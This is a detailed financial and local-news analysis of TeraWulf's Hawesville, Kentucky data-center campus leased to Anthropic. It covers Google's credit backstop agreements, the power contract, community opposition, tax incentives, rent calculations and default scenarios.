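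Jordan Chalfin, head of technology research at the credit research firm CreditSights, told The Information that the notional figure was not much cause for concern. Google can usually use or sublet a failed tenant's space, and its exposure shrinks as tenants pay their rent. The notional amount also excludes any equity or cash Alphabet might receive in return for a termination payment.

Google could also spread the cost over many years. If every covered tenant failed at once, paying $48 billion in rent evenly over ten years would come to $4.8 billion a year. Arora put Google's operating cash flow at more than $185 billion over the twelve months before the August report. But in the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet spent $132.0 billion on capital projects, slightly more than the $127.1 billion its operations brought in.

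Chalfin's argument is weakest if several tenants fail together in a slump, when Google would struggle to fill the space. That is a real possibility, because many of the guarantees seem to depend on Anthropic, directly or through Fluidstack. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, which would lose value at the same time.

Hardly any of this exposure is in effect yet. Wallstreetcn reported in August that none of the guarantees had taken effect because the projects were unfinished, although CB3 at Lake Mariner had opened in July. CB3's $600 million is less than 2% of the June total.

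### Guarantees from other technology companies

Other chip companies may be starting to offer similar support. ServerNews reported in early November 2026 that Nscale, an AI cloud company, was seeking a large guarantor for a data center that Anthropic would use. It named Nvidia, Google's main rival in AI chips, as a possible candidate, but said that neither Nvidia's participation nor the terms had been settled. If Nvidia agrees, two competing chip suppliers will be providing financial backing for data centers used by Anthropic.

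Broadcom's role is better established, but its guarantees cover the TPUs inside these data centers, which are financed separately from the buildings. Broadcom provides guarantees in many of the TPU financing agreements, according to Wallstreetcn. ServerNews has also reported that Broadcom arranged $63 billion of bank credit to supply chips to Anthropic. That is more than all of Google's signed data-center backstops combined.

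A guarantee of the rent does not cover the loans that financed the chips. If Anthropic or Fluidstack stopped paying, Google might take over a building full of computers on which those lenders had a claim. Before it could use the space, Google would have to reach an agreement with the lenders or, if they removed the equipment, replace it.

Meta and Oracle also use arrangements that keep data-center obligations off their balance sheets. Meta, for example, holds minority stakes in ventures building data centers in Louisiana and Texas. Those ventures share the cost of Meta's own expansion, whereas Google's backstops mostly support buildings that other companies have leased.

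## February to July 2026: the Hawesville site and Anthropic's lease

TeraWulf bought the Hawesville site on 2 February 2026, five months before it had a tenant. The site's aluminum smelter opened in 1969 and drew about 480 MW continuously while operating. Its owner, Century Aluminum, began shutting it down in June 2022. According to Fastmarkets' *Century’s Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump*, Century blamed soaring energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and planned to close the smelter for up to a year. It never reopened, and more than 600 people lost their jobs.

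### Why an idle smelter is worth buying

The smelter left behind a very large connection to the grid, with five 161-kilovolt lines and a working substation. Nazar Khan, TeraWulf's chief operating and technology officer, told Data Center Frontier that building the same connection today would cost an enormous amount. New overhead power lines can also take years, and a developer can't rent out a data center without power (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

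Boling (2026) reported the terms of the sale in *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans*, an article for the Hancock Clarion, the county's newspaper. TeraWulf paid $200 million in cash and gave Century 6.8% of Raylan Data Holdings, the company set up to redevelop the site. TeraWulf put the total at about $301.9 million, including the estimated value of that stake and its own transaction costs.

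Published figures for the size of the site differ. SiliconANGLE reported 790 acres, while Century's filing with the US securities regulator gave about 750. The filing is the better source because it comes from the seller. Data Center Frontier's figure of more than 250 acres covers only the land TeraWulf can build on.

TeraWulf paid about $400,000 an acre for the 750-acre site, which is in a rural county of just under 10,000 people. It was mostly paying for the grid connection, at roughly $630,000 per megawatt. Four months of Anthropic's average rent would cover the purchase, so the price looks reasonable if the existing lines let the campus open even a few months sooner.

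Century's 6.8% stake is "non-dilutive", meaning that it won't shrink if Raylan sells new shares. Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026) describes the stake as non-controlling, so TeraWulf makes the decisions. But Century will be entitled to a small part of what the campus earns after paying its lenders.

### Who supplies the power

The old lines can carry power to the site, but TeraWulf still needed a supplier. On 20 March 2026 its subsidiary Justified DataPower signed a contract with Kenergy, the cooperative that sells electricity locally, and Big Rivers Electric Corporation, the cooperative that supplies Kenergy. Big Rivers will buy the campus's power on the wholesale market run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, and TeraWulf will pay whatever that power costs.

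*Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026), which the cooperative Big Rivers Electric Corporation filed with the state regulator, describes a contract with an initial term of 15 years. For the first six years, TeraWulf must pay for at least 482 MW of demand, even if it uses less. It must also post security worth twice its highest expected monthly bill. In a grid emergency, Big Rivers can cut off the campus before it cuts off rural households.

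Anthropic's lease runs five years longer than the initial power contract. The contract provides for five-year extensions, so the gap is probably manageable, but TeraWulf will need at least one extension to run the campus for the full lease.

TeraWulf has not published a power budget. In an energy plan it filed in August, TeraWulf (2026) expected a 3% school tax on its electricity to raise about $7 million a year. That implies an electricity bill of about $230 million a year, or roughly $55 per megawatt-hour if the campus draws 482 MW all the time.

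Anthropic's average rent is about four times that amount, which helps explain how a data center can work on a site where a smelter failed. Century sold its metal at a world price, so it could not charge more when electricity became expensive. A tenant willing to pay $950 million a year for the building is less likely to leave if its power bill rises.

TeraWulf must pay the cooperatives for electricity, but it probably expects Anthropic to reimburse it. If TeraWulf had to cover that bill from the rent, electricity alone would take about a quarter of the rent. TeraWulf would then keep much less than the 85% it expected to keep after running costs on its first two Fluidstack buildings in New York.

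### The dispute in Hancock County

County officials had little say in the sale. Johnny "Chic" Roberts, the county's judge/executive (its elected head of government), told Boling in February that the county had not recruited TeraWulf and had only just learned who the buyer was. The land was already zoned for heavy industry, so TeraWulf didn't need the county to rezone it. The opponents' main chance to stop the project was therefore at the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, which had to approve the power contract.

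On 27 July the commission held a public meeting at Hancock County High School. More than a dozen residents spoke and none supported the project, according to WKMS's *With more data centers on the horizon, communities worry* (2026). Jacob Hodge, from nearby Lewisport, complained that residents had not known what was happening before the land was sold. TeraWulf's representatives attended but did not speak.

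The Clarion also surveyed residents and got 401 responses. Boling reported in *Survey shows 62% of Hancock County respondents oppose Hawesville Data Center* that only 8.5% supported the project and about 30% were neutral or unsure. About 45% said they had no trust at all that TeraWulf would keep its promises. The newspaper did not explain how it found its respondents, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true level of opposition could be lower. But the sample would have to be very skewed for a popular project to get this result.

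#### Power bills

Electricity was the most common worry in the survey. Gary Elder, a 69-year-old retiree from Lewisport, told the commission that his latest monthly bill was $440 and that he could not afford one of $1,000 or more. WKMS reported that the average Kenergy household bill in July was more than $260, up 39% in five years.

Leslie Barr, a Kenergy spokeswoman, replied that existing customers would not pay more to support data centers. The contract supports much of this, since TeraWulf must pay for its own power and any line upgrades. TeraWulf will also pay Big Rivers more than $15 million a year in extra charges and more than $10 million to use the transmission lines, and will pay Kenergy at least $1 million. TeraWulf estimates that Big Rivers has lost about $40 million in transmission income since the smelter closed.

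Some of this money should reach customers. Once Big Rivers' earnings pass a set level, it uses 60% of the excess to pay down old costs that customers would otherwise owe and returns the other 40% as bill credits. Even if all $25 million of its new income counted as excess, the credits would total only about $10 million a year across all customers.

Jamie Van Nostrand, a former chairman of the Massachusetts utility regulator, doubted that data centers would lower anyone's bills. He told WKMS that customers would probably end up paying for some of the new power plants and lines that data centers need. The Hawesville contract can't fully prevent this, because it covers only what TeraWulf owes the two cooperatives. A new buyer of this size could also raise wholesale prices across the region. Kenergy's households are partly protected from that because Big Rivers serves them largely from its own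 supply and sells its surplus on the same market.

Kerri Langlais, TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, had told Boling that the campus would not be "a new or incremental load on the local grid". That fairly describes the lines, which carried the same amount of power to the smelter. But the smelter had been shut for almost four years, so the region will have to supply nearly 500 MW more power than it did in 2025.

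#### Jobs

Many residents had hoped the smelter would reopen. The petition *Put Hancock County First*, which called for a pause in approvals, noted that Century was planning a new smelter in Oklahoma with roughly 1,000 permanent jobs. TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 people at Hawesville, including 40 operators and 15 maintenance technicians. Based on its experience in New York, it told regulators that the tenant might need up to about 95 more. Even then, the campus would have fewer than a third as many jobs as the Hawesville smelter had. Construction should employ 800 to 1,000 people at its peak.

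Mike Baker, the economic development director of the Hancock County Industrial Foundation, admitted that the county had wanted more jobs, but said a hundred was "still more than an empty smelter creating zero". He was probably right that those were the realistic options. County leaders had repeatedly asked Century about restarting the smelter and had offered to help it seek federal money, but Century told them that business conditions did not justify a restart. The sale ended any remaining chance of one, because TeraWulf is demolishing the smelter.

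#### Water, air and noise

TeraWulf's most convincing reply to environmental concerns is about water. The smelter used 550,000 gallons a day. The new campus will use closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water after the first fill, and TeraWulf says it will not take water from the Ohio River or the public supply for its operations. But the state's permit allows TeraWulf to withdraw as much water as the smelter could, so the saving depends on how TeraWulf builds and runs the cooling system.

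WEKU (2026) reported that residents also objected to air and noise pollution. TeraWulf says the campus will emit less than the smelter did, which is plausible because its main sources of emissions will be emergency equipment such as backup generators. In mid-August, TeraWulf was still assessing noise and planned to publish an update in the local paper on 27 August. The commission approved the power contract on 21 August, before the update was due.

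#### Taxes and incentives

The strongest local argument for the project is tax revenue. TeraWulf expects it to generate more than $22 million for the county, its schools and other local bodies in the first full year, from at least $15 million in property taxes and the $7 million school tax on electricity. Roberts said the county government lost about 22% of its occupational tax revenue after the smelter closed. Property tax revenue could shrink as the computers in the buildings lose value, and TeraWulf lists depreciation among the factors that could change its estimate.

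The state may give up a good deal of tax revenue in return. A 2025 Kentucky law, House Bill 775, exempts qualifying data centers from the state's 6% sales and use tax on equipment. According to Tongate and Boling's *Why are hyperscale data centers flooding Kentucky?*, a project in a county as small as Hancock qualifies with an investment of $25 million, the exemption lasts 15 to 50 years, and the law sets no limit on its value.

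TeraWulf expects Anthropic to spend about $10 billion on computers and related equipment for the campus. A sales tax exemption on all of it would be worth about $600 million, and more each time Anthropic replaced the machines. It isn't clear whether the state has approved the project for the exemption. TeraWulf's tax estimates include sales tax on electricity but none on computers. That would fit an exemption, but TeraWulf may have left out Anthropic's purchases.

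#### The regulator's decision

According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Order* (2026) of 3 June, TeraWulf asked for a final ruling by 27 July, which turned out to be the day of the public meeting. On 6 August Governor Andy Beshear issued an executive order intended to make data centers, rather than residents, pay for any increase in electricity costs. TeraWulf filed its energy plan eight days later to show that it complied. Hoptown Chronicle's *Data center developer says it is committing to Beshear’s requirements* noted that some experts doubted the executive order had much legal force without a state law behind it.

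By then Roberts had come to support the project. In February he had wanted numbers on power, water and taxes, and had said the county would not subsidize electricity "on the backs of our ratepayers". In a letter of 13 August, which TeraWulf attached to its plan, he wrote that the company had "earned my confidence" and called the campus a transformative opportunity. The survey suggests that many of his constituents disagreed.

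The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) approved the contract on 21 August. News From The States reported that the commission found the protections for other customers adequate and the rates fair. The commission also counted the reuse of an industrial site, the jobs and the tax revenue in the project's favor, according to tEDmag. Anthropic had signed its lease almost seven weeks earlier, when the campus had a grid connection but no approved power supply.

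### The lease of 6 July 2026

TeraWulf (2026) announced the lease on 6 July. Its subsidiary Raylan Data is the landlord, and Anthropic will rent about 401 MW for 20 years, with two five-year renewal options. TeraWulf expects to collect about $19 billion over the first 20 years. Rent starts in stages as TeraWulf delivers each data hall. In July, TeraWulf planned to deliver the first hall in the second half of 2027.

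The grid connection can supply 482 MW, leaving about 81 MW for cooling, electrical losses and everything else on the site. During the power case, TeraWulf had told Kentucky's attorney general that it planned about 370 MW of computing. The additional 31 MW on the same connection is worth about $73 million a year at the average rent.

TeraWulf also said in a July press release that it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the lease. Anthropic had no investment-grade rating of its own, and TeraWulf did not name the company that would provide the support. That phrase was the only public evidence of a guarantor until TeraWulf announced Google's agreements in November.

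On the news, TeraWulf's shares rose 18% during the day but closed only about 5% higher (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*). Some Hawesville residents wondered how much of the $19 billion the county would see. TeraWulf told the Clarion that the figure was revenue from Anthropic, not an investment in the community (Tongate, *20 Year Lease Signed for TeraWulf Data Center in Hawesville*). It added that the lease also includes plans for a program to support local initiatives, but gave no budget.

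### What the rent is worth

The rent averages $950 million a year, which is about $2.4 million per megawatt, or just under $200 a month per kilowatt.

The actual rent will probably start lower. Data Center Frontier reported that the rent will reflect contractual escalators, which are regular increases written into a lease. TeraWulf has not published their size. If the rent rose by 3% every year, the first full year's rent R would have to satisfy

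R × (1.03²⁰ − 1) / 0.03 = $19 billion

which makes R about $707 million. The table compares this with a smaller increase and with flat rent. It assumes that every hall is open from the start.

| Assumed yearly increase | Rent in year 1 | Rent in year 10 | Rent in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $950 million | $950 million | $950 million |
| 2% | $782 million | $935 million | $1,139 million |
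| 3% | $707 million | $923 million | $1,240 million |

Staged delivery would reduce the first year's rent further. If TeraWulf delivered 100 MW on the first day and the other 301 MW six months later, then with 3% increases it would collect about $440 million in the first twelve months, less than half the headline average.

The rent also has to cover costs and debt payments. If the margin is 85%, as at the first Fluidstack buildings, the $707 million in rent from the first full year in the table would leave about $601 million. Interest on $4.5 billion of debt at the New York bonds' rate would take $349 million. Repaying that debt in equal parts over 20 years would take another $225 million a year. That would leave about $27 million before tax, and Century could claim a share of it.

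Lenders would have the least protection at the start. In the first full year, the rent would cover the interest about twice, compared with 2.7 times on the flat average. Coverage would improve later as the rent rose and the interest fell with TeraWulf's repayment of the debt. But the owners would receive most of their money in the second half of the lease, so they would depend on Anthropic still being there to pay the rent.

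Money paid in the 2040s is also worth less than money paid today. At a discount rate of 7.75%, twenty yearly payments of $950 million are worth about $9.5 billion on the day the lease starts, half their $19 billion total. That is still about twice what TeraWulf expects to spend on construction.

### Leaving Abernathy and selling shares

On the day it announced the lease, TeraWulf also agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in the Abernathy venture in Texas to a group led by Fluidstack, its partner there. The Abernathy campus had not yet opened. TeraWulf will receive about $530 million in three installments through April 2027, about 18% more than the roughly $450 million it had invested.

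Paul Prager, TeraWulf's chief executive, said the company wanted to own its campuses and deal directly with its customers, whereas at Abernathy it shared control with its tenant. TeraWulf also needed cash for Kentucky, and selling a half-share in the Texas campus could raise some without borrowing.

In April 2026, three months before the Anthropic lease, TeraWulf sold roughly 55 million new shares at $19 each, raising about $1.04 billion. The buyers took a bigger risk than anyone who invested after July, because Hawesville still had no tenant and no approved power contract.

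The share sale and the Abernathy price total about $1.57 billion, a little over a third of the expected construction cost. Not all of that was available for building, because TeraWulf used part of the April money to pay off bridge borrowing and the last Abernathy installment is not due until 2027. TeraWulf still needed to borrow most of the cost of the campus.

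## What Google agreed to on 4 November 2026

In July TeraWulf told investors to expect an investment-grade company to back the Hawesville lease, and on 4 November it named Google as that company. Google, Anthropic, TeraWulf and TeraWulf's subsidiaries Raylan Data and Justified DataPower signed three credit support agreements that day, one for each building, according to 凤凰网.

Raylan Data is Anthropic's landlord and will owe the debt. Justified DataPower probably signed because it holds the contract for the campus's electricity, which Google will need along with the buildings if it takes Anthropic's place. According to TeraWulf's filing, Justified DataPower was also a party to the March 2026 bridge loan, so the project's lenders had already tied the power company to the buildings.

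No lender signed the agreements, and Raylan Data had not yet sold its long-term bonds. Bondholders will benefit from the money Google pays to Raylan Data or toward its debt. They will probably want Raylan Data to pledge its rights under the agreements to them, so that they can enforce Google's promise if TeraWulf doesn't.

### When Google's promise starts

Google's obligation for a building starts when the lease on its last data hall starts. Until then Google owes nothing for the building, even if Anthropic is already using most of it.

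Anthropic, however, pays rent on each hall from the day that hall's lease starts, so for a while it will owe rent that Google doesn't back. Suppose the three buildings are the same size and each has four equal halls. At the average rent, each building would bring in about $26 million a month. If three halls in one building open on time and the fourth is six months late, Anthropic would owe about $120 million on the open halls before Google's promise began.

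The larger risk in those six months is to the rest of the lease. If Anthropic failed during the delay, even with only one hall unfinished, TeraWulf would lose Google's support for the whole building, with about $6 billion of rent still to come over 20 years.

Accounts differ slightly on when the backstop starts. Faisal, relaying a Financial Times report, wrote that it starts once "the last data hall is running", which could mean the last hall on the whole campus. 凤凰网 and Moadel both say it starts separately for each building. Their version is more likely to be right, since Google would have had little reason to sign three agreements that all began on the same day.

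If TeraWulf delivers on schedule, the first agreement could take effect about a year after the signing and the last about a year and a half after it.

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic misses a payment or goes bankrupt, Google's obligation can take effect once Google receives the notice that the agreements require. Google then pays the rent due and takes over as tenant. Under certain conditions, it can instead make a termination payment, which ends its obligation.

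凤凰网 writes that Google "can" take these steps, which makes them sound optional. But Griffin reported that on the November earnings call, TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, described the lease assumption as "mandatory" and the termination payment as "debt-reducing". Lenders need Fleury's description to be correct, because they could not rely on a guarantee that Google was free not to honor.

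The two accounts are consistent if Google must normally take over the lease but may choose to make the payment instead under certain conditions. Google's 2025 agreement for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus works that way. Press accounts of the Hawesville agreements don't give the conditions, which may differ from those at Lake Mariner.

They don't give the notice periods either. If Hawesville followed the Lake Mariner timetable, Raylan Data could go about 45 days without rent, or about $117 million at the average rent for the full campus. Google would have to pay the overdue rent when it took over the lease, but Raylan Data would need cash in the meantime to pay its lenders.

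#### Why the choice of remedy matters

TeraWulf's shareholders would generally prefer Google to take over the lease. The rent would continue, Raylan Data could keep paying its lenders, and TeraWulf would still own the campus. It would also have a tenant with a much better credit rating than the one it lost.

After a termination payment, the lenders would get some or all of their money back early, but TeraWulf would have an empty building and need a new tenant. Google would also have the right to take equity in Raylan Data, which would reduce TeraWulf's share of the project.

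Faisal reported that TeraWulf plans to pay for Hawesville with about $5 billion of bonds and $1 billion of its own money. If Google paid off all $5 billion, and its share of Raylan Data equaled its payment divided by the development cost, as at Lake Mariner, it would receive about 83%.

Century Aluminum, the smelter's former owner, could also lose out. It owns 6.8% of the site's holding company. If Google took shares directly in Raylan Data, Century might keep that percentage while the holding company owned much less of the campus.

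### How much Google could owe

Reports of the Hawesville agreements give no dollar limit on Google's liability and no formula for the termination payment. The companies had announced a fixed sum for each of the first three backstops of 2025.

Fleury describes the termination payment as "debt-reducing", which suggests that its size depends on how much Raylan Data owes. If each building carried a third of $5 billion in debt, paying off one building's share would cost about $1.7 billion. If Google instead took over that building's lease at the start, it would owe about $6.3 billion in rent over 20 years, with a present value of about $3.2 billion at a 7.75% discount rate.

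On those numbers, a company with no use for the building would save about half by making the termination payment. TeraWulf would therefore have a strong reason to limit when Google can choose that option. A company that needed the computing space might still prefer the lease, because it would get a working building in return for the rent.

*谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (财联社, 2026), a news flash from the day of the announcement, reported that Google would back only part of Anthropic's obligations. *테라울프, 구글 신용 지원 등에 업고 앤트로픽 190억 달러 계약…순이익은 평가이익 덕* (송, 2026) also described Google as covering "some" of them. Neither article explains which part. The backstop may have a dollar limit or exclude some kinds of cost, or "some" could just reflect its late start and early end.

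Electricity is the most important cost that Google might have left out. If Google took over all three leases and had to reimburse TeraWulf for the campus's power, it would owe nearly a quarter more each year than the rent alone.

#### The $19 billion figure

The total expected rent is $19 billion. Moadel's summary refers to Google's "$19 billion Anthropic lease guarantee", but that figure is not a reported limit on what Google guaranteed. Google doesn't back the rent due before each agreement starts, and its exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays. It may also be able to leave the arrangement within a year or so of the last building opening.

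The agreements could still cost Google nearly that much in an extreme case. If Anthropic failed just after the last building opened, and Google had to take over all three leases with no right to make a termination payment, Google could owe almost 20 years of rent. In return, it could use about 401 MW of data-center space or try to rent it to someone else.

Alphabet's accounts may narrow the range. The total of signed backstops it reports for the end of December should be the first to include the Hawesville agreements. If that total has risen by much less than $19 billion since September, Google's maximum exposure at Hawesville is probably well below the full rent. A larger rise would be harder to interpret, because Google may have signed other deals that quarter.

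#### TeraWulf's own debt

ServerNews was also wrong to call Google the guarantor of TeraWulf's loan, because Google's obligation depends on a default by Anthropic.

Google did not guarantee Raylan Data's bonds, but its commitment is easy to mistake for a guarantee. Any termination payment from Google would go toward reducing Raylan Data's debt, so the money could end up with bondholders.

The agreements also did not provide any financing when the parties signed them. 송 noted that TeraWulf still had to arrange the borrowing and that Google's support did not mean the project was fully funded. According to 金融界, Fleury presented the agreements as a way for TeraWulf to borrow on better terms.

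### How the backstop ends

According to Griffin, Fleury said Google's support would end early once Anthropic achieved "specified investment-grade credit ratings". Faisal reports that Anthropic must hold a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects to happen in 2028.

"Strong" suggests that the lowest investment-grade rating may not be enough, but neither account gives the exact grade. It is also unclear how many rating agencies have to agree, and whether Anthropic will get the rating by 2028.

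The three-month wait gives lenders a little protection if an agency quickly reverses the rating, but probably none if a downgrade comes several years later. Neither Griffin nor Faisal mentions any duty for Google to restore the backstop if Anthropic loses the rating, and "falls away" suggests that Google's release is permanent.

If TeraWulf is right about 2028, the backstop could last for only a small part of the 20-year leases. For example, the first building's agreement might start at the end of December 2027 and the last building's at the end of June 2028. If Anthropic then completed its three months at the required rating at the end of December 2028, Google would have backed the first building for a year and the last for six months.

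If Anthropic qualifies before the last building opens, Google's promise for that building would presumably never take effect, although the published accounts don't cover this situation.

A short backstop is much less risky for Google. As a rough illustration, assume that Anthropic has a 5% chance of failing in any year, the same invented figure as in the earlier loan example. The chance that it fails during a one-year backstop is 5%. Over 20 years, the chance is

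1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The true chance could be far lower in both cases and would probably change from year to year. But the calculation shows why the exit is valuable to Google, which could leave before most of the lease's risk arises.

If Anthropic never gets the rating, Google might have to back the leases for much longer. The initial terms run to 2047 or 2048, according to 凤凰网, and Anthropic could extend them by ten years by using both renewal options. The reports don't give an end date for Google's promise or state whether it would cover the extensions.

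When Google leaves, lenders would be exchanging a promise from a company rated AA+ for one from Anthropic, which might be rated six or seven steps lower. Anthropic should by then be a tenant that many cautious investors would accept, but a long-term bondholder would have to consider whether it could keep its rating as well as get one.

### Google's fee

Google will be paid for the backstop, but the two accounts differ on who pays. Faisal reported that Anthropic and TeraWulf both do. According to Griffin, Fleury said the cost was recoverable from the tenant, Anthropic. Both could be right if TeraWulf pays some of the fee and then charges Anthropic for it, in which case Anthropic would bear most or all of the cost.

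Neither account gives the size of the fee. On $5 billion of bonds, each percentage point off the interest rate would save TeraWulf $50 million a year. If the bonds pay a fixed rate, TeraWulf would keep that saving while they remained outstanding, even if Google left in 2028. The fee would probably stop when Google's support ended.

Bond investors know that Google may leave early, so they will want extra interest if they doubt that Anthropic can replace it. TeraWulf therefore can't expect a one-year backstop to save it as much money as one that lasts until the bonds are repaid.

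If Anthropic pays the fee, it has its own reason to seek the rating, because it would save money as soon as Google's support ended. It could also use the rating to borrow or rent elsewhere on better terms. Fluidstack had no comparable reason at Lake Mariner, because TeraWulf paid Google with warrants at the start.

Google's Lake Mariner warrants covered roughly 73.5 million shares, worth about $860 million at the $11.70 closing price 凤凰网 reported for 4 November. A hypothetical fee of $50 million a year would take more than 17 years to reach that amount. If Google left Hawesville in 2028, it would probably earn much less in direct payment than it had from the warrants.

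A fee is better for TeraWulf's shareholders than warrants, which would have diluted their ownership. It also gives Google income that doesn't depend on TeraWulf's share price. However, lenders may lose one minor protection, because reports of the Hawesville deal don't mention a pledge like the one Google made of its first Lake Mariner warrants.

### The 2025 and 2026 terms compared

Google was already exposed to Anthropic at Lake Mariner, where Anthropic uses space through Fluidstack (Oladimeji, 2026, *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic*). At Hawesville, Google's obligation depends directly on Anthropic's payments.

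| Term | Lake Mariner, 2025 | Hawesville, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| Initial lease | 10 years | 20 years |
| Announced sum | $3.2 billion, a little under half of the rent | No fixed sum reported |
| Start for each building | When the building's lease starts | When the lease on the last hall starts |
| Normal remedy | Google takes over the lease | Google takes over the lease |
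| When Google can make a termination payment | After year six, or if the building is less than half equipped | Under conditions the reports don't give |
| Google's right after that payment | A share of the landlord based on the payment | Equity in the landlord, with no share reported |
| Google's compensation | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf | A fee |
| Release if the tenant's credit improves | None reported | After three months at a strong investment-grade rating |

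The Hawesville terms are not clearly better or worse for lenders. They may cover more of the rent, and the tenant is a larger company. But Google can be released from the backstop if the tenant's credit rating improves, even when most of the lease remains.

### If Anthropic defaults

The consequences of a default depend heavily on when it happens. The examples below use the reported plan of $5 billion in bonds and $1 billion from TeraWulf. They also assume three equal buildings, running costs equal to 15% of the average rent, and an interest rate of 7.75%, the rate on the New York bonds. Interest would be about $388 million a year.

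The table shows how much of that interest Google's promise could cover if Anthropic failed and Google took over every lease it was backing at the time. It excludes rent from other tenants.

| Buildings backed by Google | Yearly rent from Google | Left after running costs | Share of yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| One | $317 million | $269 million | 69% |
| Two | $633 million | $538 million | 139% |
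| Three | $950 million | $808 million | 208% |

Actual rent is likely to start below these averages, so the figures are probably too favorable for the first few years.

#### Before any building is complete

If Anthropic went bankrupt in the autumn of 2027, after TeraWulf had spent half of the $6 billion, Google would owe nothing because none of its agreements would have started. Raylan Data would still owe its bondholders $5 billion but would have no tenant.

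TeraWulf's shareholders would take the first loss. If Raylan Data had $3 billion of unspent cash and could sell the unfinished campus for half its cost, it would have $4.5 billion to repay the bonds. TeraWulf would lose its $1 billion and the bondholders would lose about $500 million, not counting any unpaid interest.

The bondholders' losses would grow as TeraWulf spent more of the cash on construction. If it had spent $5.5 billion and could again sell the campus for half its cost, Raylan Data would have only $3.25 billion to repay them, and they would lose $1.75 billion. This could happen even if many halls were open and Anthropic was already paying rent on them, as long as the lease on each building's last hall had not yet begun.

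Bondholders would therefore face the greatest danger shortly before Google's first agreement took effect. A construction delay could extend that period.

TeraWulf could seek damages from Anthropic, but if Anthropic were bankrupt, TeraWulf would have to compete with its other creditors. TeraWulf would still owe the minimum charges in its power contract. Google might rent the campus if it needed the space, but the credit support agreements would not require it to.

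#### After one of the three is complete

If TeraWulf has spent the same $5.5 billion, but the first building is fully open and Google's promise for it has taken effect, Google would normally have to take over that building's lease. It would pay about $317 million a year on average for about 134 MW of space.

Google would owe nothing for the other two buildings. Its rent on the first would cover about 69% of the interest on the whole campus's debt, leaving Raylan Data almost $120 million short each year before it repaid any principal. TeraWulf would have to find new tenants quickly, put in more money or negotiate with the bondholders.

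Even so, the bondholders would be much better off than they would be without the Google lease. After running costs, Google's 20 years of rent would be worth about $2.7 billion at a 7.75% discount rate. If the two unfinished buildings had cost $3.5 billion and sold for half that, and $500 million of cash remained, Raylan Data would have about $4.95 billion in assets against $5 billion of debt.

The bondholders would lose little in that example, but TeraWulf's shareholders could still lose their whole investment. The bondholders' small loss depends on someone wanting to buy two unfinished data centers just after Anthropic had failed. If nobody did, the bondholders would lose much more.

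Google might lose very little if it could use the building or rent it out for $317 million a year. If the building stood empty, Google would have to pay the rent with no income from it, unless the agreement allowed it to make a termination payment instead.

#### After Google's promise has ended

If Anthropic held the required rating in 2028, releasing Google, and then defaulted in 2032, Google would owe nothing under the agreements, although its stake in Anthropic would lose value. TeraWulf and its lenders would have to deal with the loss of their tenant without Google's help.

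They would at least have a finished campus to rent. At the assumed running costs, Raylan Data would need about $530 million a year, or about 56% of Anthropic's average rent, to pay those costs and the interest on the original $5 billion. A new tenant paying that much would leave nothing for principal or for TeraWulf's shareholders.

If Raylan Data had repaid some of its debt by 2032, it could accept a still lower rent. But if the bonds came due while the campus was empty, even a few months without a tenant could be serious, because Raylan Data would have to find new lenders without Anthropic's rent or Google's promise. TeraWulf's shareholders would bear the first losses, and the bondholders would bear the rest.

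## The Fluor contract and the risk of building late or over budget

Google owes nothing for a building until the lease on that building's last data hall starts, so TeraWulf and its lenders first need Fluor to finish the campus. Fluor had been preparing the project since March under a preliminary agreement. On 4 November, the day Google signed, TeraWulf gave Fluor a full contract for all three buildings.

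### From a limited notice to a full contract

The March agreement was a limited notice to proceed, which lets a contractor start certain tasks while the two sides negotiate the main contract. According to Fluor (2026), it covered master planning, early engineering and pre-construction work. Master planning determines where the buildings, power equipment and roads will go. Early engineering develops the design enough to estimate costs. Pre-construction usually includes surveying the site, drawing up a schedule and getting prices from subcontractors.

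This notice allowed Fluor to plan the campus, but TeraWulf had not committed to having Fluor build it. That suited TeraWulf, which had neither a tenant nor an approved power supply at the time. If the project had collapsed, TeraWulf would have owed Fluor for a few months of planning. Fluor announced the notice on 16 March, three days after TeraWulf signed its bridge loan. The loan probably paid for some of Fluor's work.

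The November contract covers engineering, procurement and construction, and reportedly also testing and commissioning. Fluor will complete the drawings, buy equipment, hire subcontractors and put up the buildings. It will then test each system separately. In commissioning, the last step, engineers run the power and cooling systems together and usually simulate failures. A hall that looks finished can still fail at this stage, which would delay its handover.

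Giving all of this to one company makes it harder for a builder to blame a designer when something goes wrong. But if TeraWulf ordered some of the equipment directly, Fluor may not be responsible if that equipment arrives late.

Some building work started before the full contract. TeraWulf's August energy plan described the data center as "being constructed", and *Fluor wins EPC contract on $4B Kentucky data center campus* (Obando, 2026) reported that early construction was under way when Fluor announced the award. TeraWulf must have either extended Fluor's March assignment or hired other firms for the early work.

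The companies have not disclosed the contract's value. The $4 billion in Obando's headline refers to the whole campus, and Fluor's contract is probably worth less.

### The schedule

TeraWulf plans to hand over the halls in phases from late 2027 through the second quarter of 2028. In July it expected to deliver the first hall in the second half of 2027, so the new date is still within that window, but near its end. In March the trade site Construction Dive, using figures from the data-center tracker Cleanview, expected the whole campus to be ready by the second half of 2027. That was an outside estimate made before Anthropic signed, so it is weak evidence of a delay.

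TeraWulf's record in New York suggests the schedule is realistic. The lease on the CB3 building at Lake Mariner began 11 months after Fluidstack signed it, and CB5 will have taken about 19 months if it opens by the end of March 2027. At Hawesville, TeraWulf has allowed about 17 months from signing to the first hall and up to 24 months to the last. This comparison may make the Hawesville schedule look more realistic than it is, because TeraWulf could have started work on CB3 before it had a tenant.

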